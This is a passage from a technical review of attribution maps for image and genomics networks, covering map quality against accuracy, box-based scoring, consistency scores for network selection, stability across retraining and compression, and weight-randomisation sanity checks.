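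DenseNet121, an older network, matched people best, at 38%. Agreement fell as accuracy rose beyond DenseNet121's level. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, and BagNet33, which was only 63% accurate, both scored 22% for agreement. Half of the networks did no better than the average of all the human maps, which is brightest in the middle and the same for every picture.

The trade-off is avoidable. When Fel and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty for gradients that differed from the human maps, the gradients moved closer to those maps and the networks also became more accurate, even though the penalty didn't target accuracy.

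Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared fewer networks but many more methods. They tested five ImageNet designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, plus two ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered images. They ran nine attribution methods on 2,000 images and scored the resulting maps on four measures, two based on object boxes and two on deleting or inserting pixels. No network was best on everything, and the more accurate networks did not produce maps that agreed better with the boxes.

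The adversarially trained networks were 11 to 21 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, but their maps agreed better with the boxes for the three methods the paper groups as gradient methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP). Agreement did not differ significantly for Grad-CAM and its relatives, or for methods that mask parts of the image.

A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the network respond less to tiny changes in the pixels, which removes much of the ripple from the input gradient. Grad-CAM takes its derivatives at a late layer, and masking makes large changes, so the ripple had little effect on either. This would also explain why a less accurate network can have the better gradient map. Training on mixed images also improved both accuracy and maps. The two networks trained this way were slightly more accurate than the ordinary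 ResNet-50, at 77.0% and 77.3% against 76.2%, and their maps fell between those of the ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The networks in these studies are now old. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks give better maps, using 11 networks of 7 million to 303 million parameters, three image datasets and five attribution methods. They scored each map by selecting its brightest pixels, as many as the expert's outline contains, and calculating the share that fell inside the outline. In most comparisons, the larger networks were no better.

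On two of the datasets, nearly every network had an AUROC of at least 0.98, which leaves almost no variation in accuracy to compare with the maps. The third dataset, chest X-rays that in some cases show a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), is more useful because the networks' AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. Their map scores were only 0.01 to 0.03.

Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the outlined region, and they may be right. But the outlines cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so a random map would score about 0.014. Plain gradients from DenseNet-121 scored 0.033, more than twice that, while several other networks' maps were no better than chance. Across the 11 networks, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.3 between AUROC and the plain-gradient score, below the 0.6 needed for significance at the 5% level.

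DNA allows a cleaner test because researchers can generate artificial sequences in which they know exactly which letters matter. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021) used such sequences and varied the regularisation, the measures taken during training to discourage overfitting. Networks with better test performance did not necessarily give better gradient maps. There was no clear trade-off either, and well-tuned ordinary regularisation could give both good predictions and good maps. They conclude that choosing a network to interpret requires a criterion besides test performance.

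### Correcting the maps

All of these comparisons are correlational. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) instead intervened on networks that had learned shortcuts. They pushed the networks' maps towards the right region and checked whether the networks then predicted better.

The first task was an artificial one, telling images with one cross from images with two. In training, a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer. In testing, the box was in the opposite corner, so a network that relied on it got every answer wrong. Several training methods that discouraged the network from using anything but the crosses improved both its predictions and its maps.

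They then built two similar tasks from real chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. During training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital collection, and during testing 90% came from another. In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the giveaway was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The giveaway is reversed in the test images, so an AUROC far below 0.5 means that the network has learned it. The map score is the area where the brightest pixels and the relevant region overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

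| Task and training | AUROC on test images | Overlap of the input gradient with the region |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Enlarged heart, pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Enlarged heart, ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Pneumonia, ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pneumonia, ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Pneumonia, GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |

GradMask penalises gradients outside the region. ActDiff, the paper's own method, penalises differences between the network's internal activations for an image and for a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled. For pneumonia, ActDiff turned a network that was usually wrong into one that was usually right, although the maps' overlap with the region fell slightly. GradMask gave the best overlap, but its network predicted no better than chance. For the enlarged heart, the largest gain in prediction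 came with slightly worse maps.

Viviano and colleagues now doubt whether maps can diagnose overfitting. Their explanation for the difference between the artificial and real tasks is convincing. A network that ignores the corner of the image can't use a box placed there. But the direction of an X-ray changes the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network can use only the right region and still rely on the wrong cue, which no map of locations could reveal.

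Their results for ordinary training are somewhat more favourable to maps. When they trained networks on data without the giveaway, the AUROC for the enlarged heart rose from 0.70 to 0.93 and the overlap from 0.40 to 0.48. For pneumonia, the AUROC rose from 0.20 to 0.76 and the overlap from 0.10 to 0.17. The overlap also rose for Integrated Gradients and a masking method. Fixing the data improved both predictions and maps, although the comparison is imperfect because the test images also differed between the two conditions. Penalising the map, by contrast, can change the map without removing the shortcut.

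### Similar accuracy, different maps

If accuracy determined the map, networks that predict equally well would have similar maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared six networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They kept the main part of each network fixed and trained a small final part ten times, from different random starts and on different splits of the data.

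Grad-CAM maps from repeated trainings of the same design were very similar, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Much of this similarity arises because the ten versions share all the layers that Grad-CAM displays. Grad-CAM maps from different designs agreed only weakly to moderately. With a method that masks small patches, the average correlation between designs was close to zero, except between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19, where it was 0.35.

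The correlations between the six networks' predictions and people's ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, with DenseNet161 (0.63) and Barlow Twins (0.62) among the most accurate. Yet DenseNet161 had the least consistent Grad-CAM maps of the six from one training run to the next (0.78), while ResNet152, among the weakest predictors, had some of the most consistent (0.99).

Maps that differ between networks may still be faithful. Ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by judging quality. The two VGG networks seem to have done this. After Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity, while those of the other four networks still had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG maps also differed most from the rest, as expected if those networks use different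 information. So a network's accuracy score doesn't show which cues it uses or whether people use the same ones.

### Scoring maps against boxes

In most of these studies, a map counts as good if it falls on the object. Besides the AUROC, two measures of this are common. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside the object's box or outline, and relevance mass is the share of the map's total score that lies inside it. Both take little compute and need no human judges once the outlines exist.

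Such scores assume, as Nourelahi and colleagues state, that the information the network uses to label an image lies on the object. A low score counts against the map if this assumption holds, but a faithful map will also score low if the information lies elsewhere. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a network that relies on a cross added to its images. A person would call a map that highlights the cross bad, although it correctly shows which pixels the network uses. For the same reason, the COVID-19 maps that marked the laterality letters would have scored badly against an outline of the lungs. Box scores therefore measure plausibility, using the box as a substitute for a person's judgment.

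Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks may often use what lies outside the object. They define overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. From each full image, they removed the pixels the network needed least until only 5% were left. On CIFAR-10, one ordinary network classified these remnants with 92.5% accuracy, the same as for full images. Four people who classified a sample of the remnants got 19.2% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

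One study searched ImageNet images for small sets of pixels that were enough for the Inception v3 network to be at least 90% confident. On average, these sets made up 9% of the image. The pixels often lay away from the object, such as on the plate and table around a pizza, the bamboo beside a panda, or the sky behind a traffic light.

These patterns also work on test images, so they are not ordinary overfitting. New networks trained only on the 5% of pixels kept from each image reached about the same test accuracy as networks trained on full images. Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the kept pixels contain real statistical signals. That is partly right, but they used the original network's prediction to choose which pixels to keep, so the positions of the kept pixels could themselves reveal the class.

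There is also reason for caution because a set of pixels can be enough for a prediction without being what the network mainly uses on the full image. The object might be enough as well. The concentration near the borders of ImageNet pictures may also be partly due to the search method. When Carter and colleagues tried the same gradient-based search on CIFAR-10, it favoured the edges of the image more than their slower, exhaustive search did. Still, the results show that a network can be accurate on a standard benchmark using evidence outside any box around the object.

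A box can also cover much more than the network uses. Suppose a network identifies a bird only by its beak, which fills 5% of the box, and a faithful map marks the beak and gives every other pixel zero. A random pixel inside the box scores higher than one outside it 5% of the time and ties 95% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525, hardly better than noise. The same map gets a perfect score in the pointing game. A smooth blob over the whole bird would do well on both measures, even if the network used only the beak.

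Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, show that attribution maps can get better at locating tumours without clearly becoming more faithful to the network. They trained networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version had an extra training term that encouraged its Grad-CAM map to move with the image when it was flipped or cropped. This raised the pointing-game score from 27% to 36% and relevance mass from 11% to 18%, while accuracy hardly changed. Of three faithfulness measures based on removing or restoring pixels, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

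For pituitary tumours, both versions were over 94% accurate, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the tumour less than 13% of the time. Grad-CAM may be at fault. But the maps could also be accurate if the network doesn't need the tumour to make its prediction. Earlier work had found that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from the rest of the picture, partly because of how people chose the slices. Comparing the map with the box around the tumour isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

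With plain gradients, there is less doubt about whether a poor score comes from the network or the attribution method. The gradient is exactly the network's sensitivity to each pixel, so if one network's gradients fall on the bird more than another's, the networks differ in what they are sensitive to. When Jia and colleagues find better plain-gradient scores for a more accurate network, they show that its sensitivity is more concentrated on the bird, not that its map describes the network more faithfully.

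### Poor networks and good ones

The studies probably conflict partly because they cover different ranges of accuracy. A network that does little better than chance hasn't learned what distinguishes the classes, so its maps are unlikely to highlight anything relevant. Making it more accurate should also improve its maps. A network that is already accurate can improve further by using background, texture or photographers' habits, and these gains may leave its maps unchanged or shift them away from the object.

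| Study | Networks | Performance | Standard for a good map | Did better prediction go with better maps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, birds | 7 | 50–77% accuracy | Box around the bird | Yes, but because of AlexNet |
| Jia and colleagues, trees | 7 | 93–98% accuracy | Traced trees | Yes, on 108 test images |
| Fel and colleagues | 84 | Up to 86% accuracy | Regions people marked | Not among the most accurate |
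| Nourelahi and colleagues | 12 | 40–77% accuracy | Box around the object | No |
| Cedro and Chlebus, collapsed lung | 11 | AUROC 0.77–0.87 | Traced disease | Weakly, if at all |
| Labelson and colleagues | Various regularisation | Not comparable | Known answer in artificial DNA | No |

The bird results fit this account well, because the correlation disappears when the one very poor network is left out. The results across training, which include networks that had barely begun to learn, also fit, as does the decline that Fel and colleagues found at the top of the accuracy range. AlexNet was also the worst design on both box measures in the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues. They found no overall relation between accuracy and map quality despite a wide range of accuracy, but five of the six least accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and improves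 gradient maps. This could hide a relation among the ordinary networks.

The tree results don't fit this explanation, because every network was at least 92% accurate, yet the correlations were higher than for the birds. With seven networks and 108 photographs, this could be luck, or DenseNet and VGG-11 may happen to suit both the task and the scoring. Or perhaps 93% is not a high score on an easy yes-or-no question, in which case the explanation needs a better measure of a good network than percentage accuracy. The range of accuracy plausibly explains much of the disagreement, but nobody has tested this directly by training one design to many levels of accuracy and scoring the finished networks on the same images.

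Differences in design also make networks hard to compare. AlexNet and DenseNet differ in depth, resolution and how they shrink their feature maps, all of which can change a map's appearance without changing what the network has learned. Experiments that train one design on separate parts of the data avoid this problem, and they found that both predictions and maps became less consistent as the parts shrank. Labelson and colleagues come even closer to the right comparison, because they varied the training and had a known answer. They concluded that very poor test accuracy is a good reason to reject a network, but that among networks that all predict well, the most accurate one does not necessarily give the best map. This matters most to anyone who plans to learn from a map. Researchers have since compared 327 genomics networks to look for a better way to choose among them.

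## Choosing which trained network to interpret

A biologist studying which DNA letters control a gene can choose to interpret any network that predicts well, because the network is only a tool for learning about the cell. But an auditor explaining what a hospital's diagnostic network relies on must interpret that network, even if its attribution maps are noisy.

For discovery, a sensible procedure has five steps:

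1. Train several candidates, with different random starting weights and different training settings.
2. Drop the candidates that predict poorly on validation data.
3. Make maps of the same large set of inputs with each remaining network, and score how consistently the same patterns recur.
4. Choose a network, having decided beforehand how much accuracy to give up for more consistent maps.
5. Check the chosen network's predictions and maps on data that played no part in the choice.

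The last step matters because the best score among many candidates is usually partly luck. Really fresh data can also be hard to find. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common practice of holding out whole chromosomes still leaves similar sequences in both the training and the test data.

### A comparison with a known answer

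Majdandzic and colleagues (2022) tried this kind of selection on artificial DNA, in which they knew which letters mattered. They generated 20,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted motifs in them. The networks had to distinguish between sequences with at least three "core" motifs, drawn from a set of five, and sequences with other motifs.

They used 26 training settings, which combined seven training methods with a choice of ReLU or an exponential function in the first layer, and a choice of whether to use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard mean and spread. Fifteen random starts for each setting gave 390 networks. They report keeping 327 networks with an AUROC above 0.97, but the counts in their results table add up to 317.

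For each of these networks, they made plain gradient maps of the sequences with core motifs and calculated the attribution signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean score at the planted motifs divided by the mean of the ten highest scores elsewhere. They used the highest background scores because people look for motifs among the tall letters of a map. At a ratio of 1, the ten tallest background letters are, on average, as tall as the motif letters.

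| Training | Batch normalisation | First layer | AUROC | k-mer score | k-attr-mean score | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | No | ReLU | 0.982 | 0.425 | 0.267 | 0.943 |
| Input noise | Yes | Exponential | 0.981 | 1.104 | 0.784 | 2.979 |
| Standard | No | ReLU | 0.974 | 0.645 | 0.410 | 0.783 |
| Standard | Yes | ReLU | 0.981 | 1.101 | 0.254 | 1.481 |
| Standard | No | Exponential | 0.976 | 0.547 | 0.667 | 1.721 |
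| Adversarial | No | ReLU | 0.973 | 0.125 | 0.240 | 0.471 |
| Adversarial | No | Exponential | 0.977 | 0.104 | 0.525 | 1.148 |

The two settings with input noise (small random numbers added to the training sequences) differ by only 0.001 in AUROC, and the one with the higher AUROC gave the worse maps. With ReLU and no batch normalisation, the false peaks were slightly taller than the motifs. With the exponential function and batch normalisation, the motifs were three times as tall as the false peaks.

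Across all 26 settings, the correlation between the published averages for AUROC and signal-to-noise ratio is only 0.24. This is partly because the AUROC cut-off at 0.97 leaves only averages between 0.973 and 0.983. But anyone choosing among good networks faces the same narrow range.

A gradient map with a low ratio can still be faithful, because the network is sensitive to those background letters. Choosing another network gives the biologist a function that is easier to learn from, but it doesn't describe the first network any more accurately.

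### Two consistency scores

Nobody knows where all the important letters are in real DNA, so researchers can't calculate the signal-to-noise ratio. Majdandzic and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that don't require knowing those positions. Both rely on the idea that a real motif appears in many sequences, while noise differs from one sequence to the next.

The k-mer score compares short words. In each sequence, they marked the positions with the top 10% of attribution scores and extended each run of marked positions by two letters at one end, because noisy maps often miss part of a motif. They then counted the six-letter words in all runs of at least six letters, over all the maps from one network, and converted the counts to frequencies p(w). They also calculated the frequency q(w) of each word in the complete sequences. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure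 of how far one set of frequencies is from another:

score = Σ p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w)), over all words w

Suppose there are only four words, all equally common in the sequences. If the highlighted runs also contain all four equally often, the score is 0. If they contain only two of the words, equally often, the score is log 2, or 0.69.

The k-attr-mean score uses the attribution scores themselves:

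1. Apply the one-hot correction, which subtracts the mean of the four derivatives at each position.
2. Average the four corrected scores over a window of three positions.
3. Since the four averages add up to zero, convert them to three numbers without losing information. These define an arrow in three-dimensional space.
4. Keep the positions with the top 10% of scores in each sequence.
5. Describe each arrow's direction by two angles, and divide the possible angles into squares 0.1 radians wide. Add each arrow's squared length to its square. (One sentence in the paper gives the inverse of the squared length, which looks like a slip because it would give the weakest scores the most weight.)
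6. Scale the totals to add up to 1, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this grid and a copy blurred over 0.5 radians.

A motif produces nearly the same arrows wherever it occurs, so its arrows fall in a few squares of the grid, and blurring changes the grid a lot. If the arrows point in all directions, blurring changes the grid little and the score is low.

### How well the scores work

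Majdandzic and colleagues found that both scores generally rose with the signal-to-noise ratio. They describe the k-mer score as a quick way to eliminate most poor networks and k-attr-mean as more sensitive. The published averages across the 26 settings support this, with correlations of 0.38 for the k-mer score and 0.83 for k-attr-mean.

However, most of the correlation for k-attr-mean comes from the difference between the two kinds of first layer. All 13 exponential settings have higher k-attr-mean scores than all 13 ReLU settings, and their maps are generally much cleaner. The correlation is 0.64 within the exponential settings but only 0.11 within the ReLU settings. The pattern is reversed for the k-mer score, with correlations of 0.24 within the exponential settings and 0.82 within the ReLU settings.

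For ReLU networks with standard training, for example, k-attr-mean ranks the settings with and without batch normalisation in the wrong order. It is higher without batch normalisation (0.410) than with it (0.254), even though the networks without it have a lower signal-to-noise ratio (0.783 against 1.481). The k-mer score ranks the two settings correctly. The comparison is shaky because only four of the fifteen networks with batch normalisation passed the accuracy filter. Still, someone choosing among ReLU networks should probably calculate both scores rather than rely on k-attr-mean alone.

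The conclusions were similar for maps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and for other word lengths, window sizes and cut-offs. But the evidence that the scores identify better maps comes mainly from this one artificial task. A stronger test would plant motifs under different rules, choose networks by the scores alone, and only then check the maps against the known answer.

### How much accuracy to give up

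Majdandzic and colleagues also applied the scores to 26 existing networks that predict ATAC-seq measurements of how accessible each stretch of DNA is. They used 3,968 sequences from one human cell line. They had no known correct maps for comparison, so they compared the maps of three networks by eye and found that known motifs were clearer for networks with higher scores. This is much weaker evidence than the signal-to-noise ratio, but the results are useful for illustrating how to choose a network.

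| Network | Correlation with the measurements | k-mer score | k-attr-mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResidualBind-32 (task) | 0.686 | 0.087 | 0.257 |
| ResidualBind-base (task) | 0.670 | 0.103 | 0.304 |
| CNN-base (all) | 0.605 | 0.142 | 0.494 |
| CNN-32 (all) | 0.596 | 0.140 | 0.529 |
| Basset, trained on yes-or-no labels | 0.515 | 0.021 | 0.567 |

The first four networks all predict the amount of signal and have an exponential first layer, as does Basset. The first is the most accurate of the 26 networks. Someone willing to accept a correlation up to 0.02 lower would choose ResidualBind-base (task), which has the highest k-attr-mean score of the three networks within that limit. With a limit of 0.09, they would choose CNN-32 (all), whose score is about twice that of the most accurate network.

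Choosing by k-mer score gives the same network at a limit of 0.02, but at 0.09 CNN-base (all) comes out slightly ahead. Basset has the second-highest k-attr-mean score of all 26 networks but the lowest k-mer score. A disagreement this large is a good reason to look at the maps before trusting either score.

Jia and colleagues instead combined accuracy and map quality in a weighted sum. A limit on lost accuracy is easier to justify, because it doesn't require deciding how much accuracy a gain in consistency is worth. The limit should depend on the purpose. A loss of 0.02 may be no more than the difference between two random starts, while a loss of 0.09 could mean that the network has missed some of the patterns the biologist is looking for.

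### What a high score can hide

A network that has learned only a few patterns can get a higher k-mer score than one that has learned many, as Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that all 4,096 six-letter words are equally common. A network whose maps highlight a single word gets a score of log 4,096, or 8.3. A network that has learned more, and whose maps highlight five words equally often, gets log(4,096/5), or 6.7.

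The accuracy filter helps with this, since a network that misses important motifs should predict worse. But it doesn't help when the motifs the network did learn are enough for good predictions. Majdandzic and colleagues suggest also measuring the diversity of the recurring patterns. They also note that a motif whose effect depends on its neighbours can look inconsistent, and that a network that predicts many things at once may learn so many patterns that the score becomes less sensitive.

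A more serious problem is that maps can be consistent and still misrepresent the biology. Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq, inserts itself more readily into some DNA sequences than others. Nagai and colleagues note that researchers can correct this bias only in part. A network trained on the uncorrected data can improve its predictions by learning the enzyme's preferences, which would then recur in its maps just as a real motif does.

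Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, found a possible case in three large DNA networks trained to predict where proteins bind. Two of the proteins were SP1, which binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP, which binds in regions rich in A and T. The networks had learned to predict binding, but with each of the five attribution methods, the regions their maps highlighted rarely overlapped the known binding sites. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the maps followed the general mix of letters instead of the binding sites.

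They didn't calculate consistency scores. But a network that relies on the amount of G and C could well highlight the same GC-rich words in many sequences and get a high k-mer score. Laboratory experiments could expose such errors, but Zhou and colleagues used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers and found such experiments in only 2.81% of them. Nearly half of the papers relied on visual inspection.

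### Stability across retraining

Attribution maps can be consistent across inputs without being stable across networks. One network's maps can highlight the same motif in every sequence, while those of another network trained in the same way highlight a different one. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) measure stability with an idea from learning theory: a good explanation of an image shouldn't depend much on whether that image was in the training data.

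One method divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, each on four of the parts. For each image, it compares the map from the network that didn't train on that image with the maps from the four that did. The distance between two maps is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. If both networks classify the image correctly, their maps should be similar. If only one does, the maps should differ, because the same evidence should not support two different answers.

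Their first measure, MeGe, is calculated from the pairs in which both networks are correct:

MeGe = 1/(1 + mean distance)

A mean distance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8, and identical maps give 1. The second measure, ReCo, measures how well a single distance cut-off separates pairs in which both members are correct from pairs in which one is wrong. A value of 1 means perfect separation.

MeGe cannot fall below 0.5 with this distance, but the paper reports values of 0.40 for plain gradients and 0.36 for SmoothGrad. The calculation must have differed from the description, so new MeGe values can't be safely compared with the published ones.

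Both measures fell when Fel and colleagues added noise to some of the networks' layers or mislabelled some of the training images, but a common faithfulness measure hardly changed. A faithfulness measure should behave this way, because a map can accurately describe a damaged network. Faithfulness scores therefore cannot show which network is worth interpreting.

MeGe and ReCo are each computed from five networks, so they describe a way of training rather than a single network. They can help a biologist choose an architecture or training method, and the scores of Majdandzic and colleagues can then help choose one of the resulting networks. Multiplying a gradient by the input inflates MeGe, because all five maps then contain the same image.

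Retraining a network can change its attribution maps substantially. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets and compared their gradient maps. On a seizure dataset, the networks were about 97.5% accurate, but two networks with different random starts shared on average only 12% of their five top-scoring features for the same input, less than the 14% shared by one network's maps of two different inputs. On a census dataset, two networks shared 83%, so the overlap is worth measuring for each problem.

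How stable the maps look can also depend on how the candidates differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, or only dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about the most important features. The differences between the three sources of variation were smaller on images. Candidates that differ only in the order of their training data could therefore make the maps look more stable than they are.

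Attributions can be more consistent across trained networks for groups of features than for single features. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan vehicle routes, using four random starts for each design. Two networks of the same design agreed on the most important stop only about half the time, but they agreed on the most important family of features 63% to 99% of the time, depending on the design. A biologist who only needs to know which family of proteins matters may therefore get the same answer from several candidate networks, even if they disagree about individual letters.

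Stability also depends on the attribution method. *Position: Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026) found that the architecture that looked most stable changed with the method, although all the networks had an AUROC above 0.99. Candidate networks should therefore be compared using the method that will produce the final maps.

### Which candidates to train

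Choosing by consistency score can only find the best of the available networks, so it helps to start with good ones. In the artificial DNA experiment, the exponential first layer gave the most reliable improvement, raising the average signal-to-noise ratio in all 13 comparisons with ReLU.

The derivatives may explain this. Suppose a unit in the first layer detects a motif, and its input is 4 for a strong match and 1 for a weak one. ReLU has a derivative of 1 in both cases, so it passes back the gradient unchanged. The exponential function has a derivative of about 55 for the strong match and 2.7 for the weak one. Weak matches in the background therefore contribute about a twentieth as much to the map as strong matches, other things being equal. Nagai and colleagues similarly say that such functions amplify regulatory signals and suppress the background.

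Batch normalisation raised the ratio in all six comparisons between exponential networks, but its effect on ReLU networks was mixed. Input noise improved the ratio in three of four comparisons with standard training. Manifold mixup, which trains the network on blends of the internal activations for two examples, lowered it in all four. Regularisation does not consistently improve attribution maps, so each method needs testing.

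Adversarial training lowered the ratio in both comparisons, from 1.721 to 1.148 and from 0.783 to 0.471. This is surprising because adversarially trained image networks often have cleaner gradient maps. One possible reason is that a slightly changed photograph is still a plausible photograph, but changing the four numbers that represent a DNA letter by up to 0.05 gives something that isn't DNA. Majdandzic and colleagues tried only one size of change, though, so a smaller one might work better.

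Even for images, adversarial training can make a network less accurate. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when they added noise to the image. However, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

The maps also changed more relative to the change in the network's output. Bhusal and colleagues treat this as a loss of stability, but part of it may come from their measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in output. Adversarial training makes the output change less, so the same change in the map gives a larger value. When they added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps, this measure improved clearly on one dataset but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10.

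They motivate the blurring with a bound for a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is the activation function. When the input moves from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

(largest value of |H″|) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

The second derivative H″ measures how sharply H curves, so less curvature guarantees a more stable gradient. But the second derivative of the exponential function has no upper limit, and exponential networks gave the best DNA maps. A network chosen only for low curvature may therefore not be the best for discovery.

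Another option is to train a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input does. Fel and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10 and found a ReCo of 0.81 for plain gradients and 0.90 for SmoothGrad, compared with 0.15 for both methods on an ordinary ResNet-18. All the networks compared were about 78% accurate. Ordinary networks can exceed 90% on this dataset, so the result doesn't show that 1-Lipschitz networks can match the accuracy of the best ordinary ones.

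### Combining networks instead of choosing one

When good candidate networks disagree, the user can average their attribution scores instead of choosing one network, as Caraker and colleagues recommend for unstable rankings. Black and colleagues found that the maps of two separate ensembles agreed more closely as the number of networks in each increased. In their tests, averaging roughly doubled agreement on the main measures. However, the user must keep all the networks and run each one for every map.

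In *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues reduce this computation by training one new network to imitate an ensemble of ten. The new network learns to predict both the average of the ten predictions and how much they vary. Its maps varied less between random starts than those of ordinary networks and were closer to the ensemble's average map. Once trained, it needs about 90% less computation than the ensemble.

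They assume the ensemble's average map best reflects the biology, but averaging, like smoothing, cannot remove a bias that all ten networks learned from the same data, such as Tn5's sequence preferences. So the combined network needs the same checks as a single one, including tests that remove a motif from real sequences or insert it into random ones.

Simulations can help researchers choose an architecture before they train on real data. With *seqgra*, a program for genomics, they plant rules in artificial sequences and see which architectures recover them. This helps them reject architectures that fail on simple rules, but one that succeeds may still miss the more complicated rules in a real genome.

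### When the network is already in use

An auditor cannot replace the hospital's network with one that has cleaner maps. If the hospital's network is sensitive to meaningless background pixels, another network's clean map would hide that sensitivity, which the audit should report. The auditor can still use several attribution methods, smooth the maps, or change the input and rerun the network, as long as every test uses the network that makes the hospital's predictions.

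An attribution map made for an audit may no longer apply once the network is retrained, even if the training data barely changes. On a credit dataset with 800 examples, Black and colleagues removed one training example and retrained the network. On average, the old and new networks shared only about half of their five top-scoring features for the same applicant.

Compression creates a similar problem. Developers often shrink a network to run on a phone or a medical device. They either prune it, which removes weights or whole channels, or distill it, which trains a smaller network to imitate the original. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* that compression can change Grad-CAM maps even when the predictions stay correct.

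Park and colleagues compared networks on photographs with outlined objects, counting only correct predictions. The brightest point of the map lay inside the object 80.2% of the time for the original network, 75% for the two pruned versions, and 67.3% for the distilled one. They conclude that compressed networks use the wrong parts of the image. The outlines alone can't establish this, but a real shift towards the background would matter to an auditor. Either way, the original network's map is not a safe guide to the compressed one.

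To preserve the maps, they penalized differences between the original and compressed networks' maps during compression. With distillation, this raised the share of brightest points that fell inside the object to 79.1%. But, as in the chest X-ray experiments, a penalty on the maps can change them without changing what the network relies on. An auditor could check for this by covering the same parts of an image for both networks and comparing how their predictions change.

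## Testing whether a map depends on what the network learned

With some attribution methods, changing the network barely changes the map, although an auditor who compares a network's maps before and after compression assumes that it would. An edge detector, an image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no network, but its output can look very similar to an attribution map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to identify methods that behave like edge detectors.

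### Randomising the weights

The first test destroys what the network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. Make a map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Make a new map of the same image and measure how similar it is to the first.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

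If the method depends on what the network learned, the similarity should fall. In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixels' scores, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth compared histograms of the edge directions in each map. As a check, the paper also compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures gave values close to 0.

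They ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals at each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In one example, the guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights.

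The measures sometimes gave conflicting results. For Inception v3, the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps stayed about as high as that of the guided backpropagation maps, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird in the photograph remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute scores stayed correlated with the original ones. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

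### Training on shuffled labels

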